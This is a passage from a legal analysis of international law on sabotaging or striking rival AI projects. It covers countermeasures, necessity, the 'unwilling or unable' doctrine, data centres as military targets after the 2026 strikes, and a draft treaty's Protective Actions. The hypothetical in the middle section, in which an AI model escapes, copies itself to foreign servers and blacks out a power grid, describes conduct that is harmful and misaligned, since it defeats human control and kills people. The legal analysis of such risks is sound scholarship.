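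A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law, so it requires an earlier wrong by that other state. Under the 1986 rule on armaments, building the AI is not such a wrong. The rival in Case A would have a better claim to take countermeasures if the government had already threatened it unlawfully or broken into its power companies.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Corrupting a training run might count as reversible if the engineers could start again from a clean copy. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the injured state should normally demand that the other comply and give notice before it acts, although the articles allow urgent measures and Britain denies that notice is always necessary. The only legitimate purpose of a countermeasure is to make the other state change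 its behaviour, and its government has no reason to do so if the engineers blame the failed run on bad luck.

A state may rely on **the plea of necessity** even if the other state has done nothing unlawful. Breaking a rule must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state relying on the plea must not have helped to create the danger.

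The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Hungary had stopped work on dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, arguing that they would damage the environment. The Court rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were too uncertain, but added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

Someone who is sure that superintelligence will kill everyone could rely on that remark to sabotage even a project like Case B, where nobody has done anything wrong. But a court would want proof, and experts disagree about whether the danger exists. The saboteur would also have to show that negotiation could not have worked. A government with its own self-improving AI would find the plea especially hard to make, because it had contributed to the race. Even if the plea succeeded, the government might owe the company compensation.

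Necessity, unlike countermeasures, could therefore cover covert sabotage in Case B even if the company's government had not first broken the law, though it would probably fail on present evidence. Countermeasures suit Case A better, but only after the government has broken the law, and preferably if the saboteur admits what it is doing.

### When the host government does not act

A rival may want to use force against a private developer because the developer's government does nothing. Some states claim a right to do so when the host government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Turkey made this kind of argument in 1996 to justify operations against militants in northern Iraq, and the United States used the doctrine to defend its 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden in Pakistan.

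Terranova calls the doctrine controversial in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*. Even the doctrine's supporters require that the private group has carried out an armed attack or is about to. The doctrine therefore gives a rival no right to bomb the company in Case B for training a dangerous model, or the group in Case C for its announcement.

The doctrine might matter after an AI escapes. Suppose Case B's model has blacked out a neighbouring country's power grid for two weeks, hundreds of people have died, and the company's government refuses to shut the model down. The neighbour could argue that the government is unwilling to act. But lawyers dispute whether a private group can commit an armed attack, and it is even less clear whether a company can commit one by accident.

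The model might also copy itself to servers in a poor country that does not know how to remove it. That country would be unable to act, although it had done nothing to cause the attack. Terranova expects AI to put the least developed countries in this position, and proposes dropping "unable" from the doctrine so that a state can use force only where the host is unwilling. Her proposal protects countries that would accept help, since even a government that cannot remove the model can let foreign engineers in. But the proposal would disadvantage the victim state if the host had no working government to ask.

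### Data centres as targets

Once a war has started, the law of armed conflict determines what each side may attack. A lawful target must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. Anything that does not meet both conditions is civilian. A data centre can be a lawful target or a civilian object, depending on what its computers are used for.

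This became a practical question on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian Shahed drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. Some accounts say all three sites were hit, but it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

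The civilian effects were immediate. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, reports that services at payment firms and banks were disrupted and that the taxi and delivery platform Careem took 48 hours to recover fully. The Intercept (2026) reports that on 11 March an Iranian news agency named dozens more facilities as suitable targets, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google.

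UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* and Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security, both say there is no public evidence that the damaged sites were doing military work. The American armed forces buy cloud computing from Amazon, but they generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think any military use of these sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data.

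An Amazon building is a military target only if that particular building serves an army or the army intends to use it. A contract between Amazon and the army is not enough. Most lawyers think an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the centres neither had a military use nor were almost certain to get one. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes.

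Iran's stated motive does not settle the matter. Klonowska and Schmitt quote Iranian state television as saying the purpose was "to identify" the centres' role in supporting the enemy. That would count heavily against Iran, because an attacker must check a target before it fires. The Intercept reports that the purpose was to "highlight" that role, which would at least imply that Iran thought it already knew what the role was. Iran has not published evidence of that role.

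If part of a data centre serves the army, the whole building usually becomes a lawful target. The attacker must still avoid excessive civilian harm. The United States and Israel would not count the destruction of civilian servers inside the building towards that harm, while the Red Cross would. The Red Cross also holds that the attacker must hack the military servers instead of bombing the building if hacking is feasible and would give the same military advantage.

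If the two rivals were at war, Case A's data centre would be a lawful target while the AI trained or ran there. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a centre does not become a target merely because it trained a military AI in the past. A self-improving AI may never finish training, so its data centre could remain a target throughout the war. Case B's data centre is civilian unless an army uses it or plans to, and a rival's fear that the government might one day seize the model does not change that.

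The attacker may find it hard to tell which kind of data centre it is looking at. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) explains that cloud companies move work between sites and hide what each site is doing. She recommends that armies keep their AI off shared commercial systems as far as possible, which would protect civilians but also make the military data centres easier to find.

Turchin and Denkenberger also list scientists as possible targets. Civilian engineers lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the Red Cross generally regards scientists' work as indirect participation. Tsagourias argues that Iranian nuclear scientists could be lawful targets because their expertise was hard to replace. His argument might extend to a few of Case A's engineers, but it should not extend to Case B's, who are not working for either side's war effort.

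A rival that strikes first must comply with both the law on the use of force and the rules on targets. Case A's data centre may be an obvious military objective, but bombing it in March would still be unlawful under the law on the use of force.

### Article XII of the draft treaty

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow such strikes by agreement. Its Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware.

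Except in emergencies, the draft requires a party to first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party may not annex territory or change a government. It must also publish its reasons and state what would make it stop. The treaty's executive council reviews the action only after the party has taken it.

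Parties also promise not to regard measured Protective Actions as provocative, and not to retaliate against them. These promises are meant to solve Turchin and Denkenberger's problem by treaty. They might reduce the risk of war between parties if the country whose data centre was destroyed agrees that the attack was measured.

The article says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. The *Caroline* formula requires an armed attack to be imminent, but under Article XII the imminent event can be the start of a training run. A company that planned no attack on anyone could therefore be a target, as in Case B.

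The treaty could not bind a state that had not joined. If China stayed out, the parties could agree among themselves that bombing a Chinese data centre was not aggression, but China would keep its rights under the UN Charter, including the right to defend itself if the bombing was an armed attack.

Parties are in a different position because they have agreed to the article. A state can consent to foreign force on its own territory, and African Union members have accepted in their founding treaty that the Union may intervene against genocide and other grave crimes. Lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent in advance to force that it later opposes. A government that withdrew its consent just before a strike would have a strong argument that the strike was unlawful.

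Under Article 103, the Charter also prevails over any conflicting treaty. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, so a clause that actually authorised force against non-parties would probably be invalid. The drafters could limit military action to cases where the target state consents at the time or the Security Council authorises it. The Council can act against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, but the United States, China or Russia could veto any strike on its own data centres.
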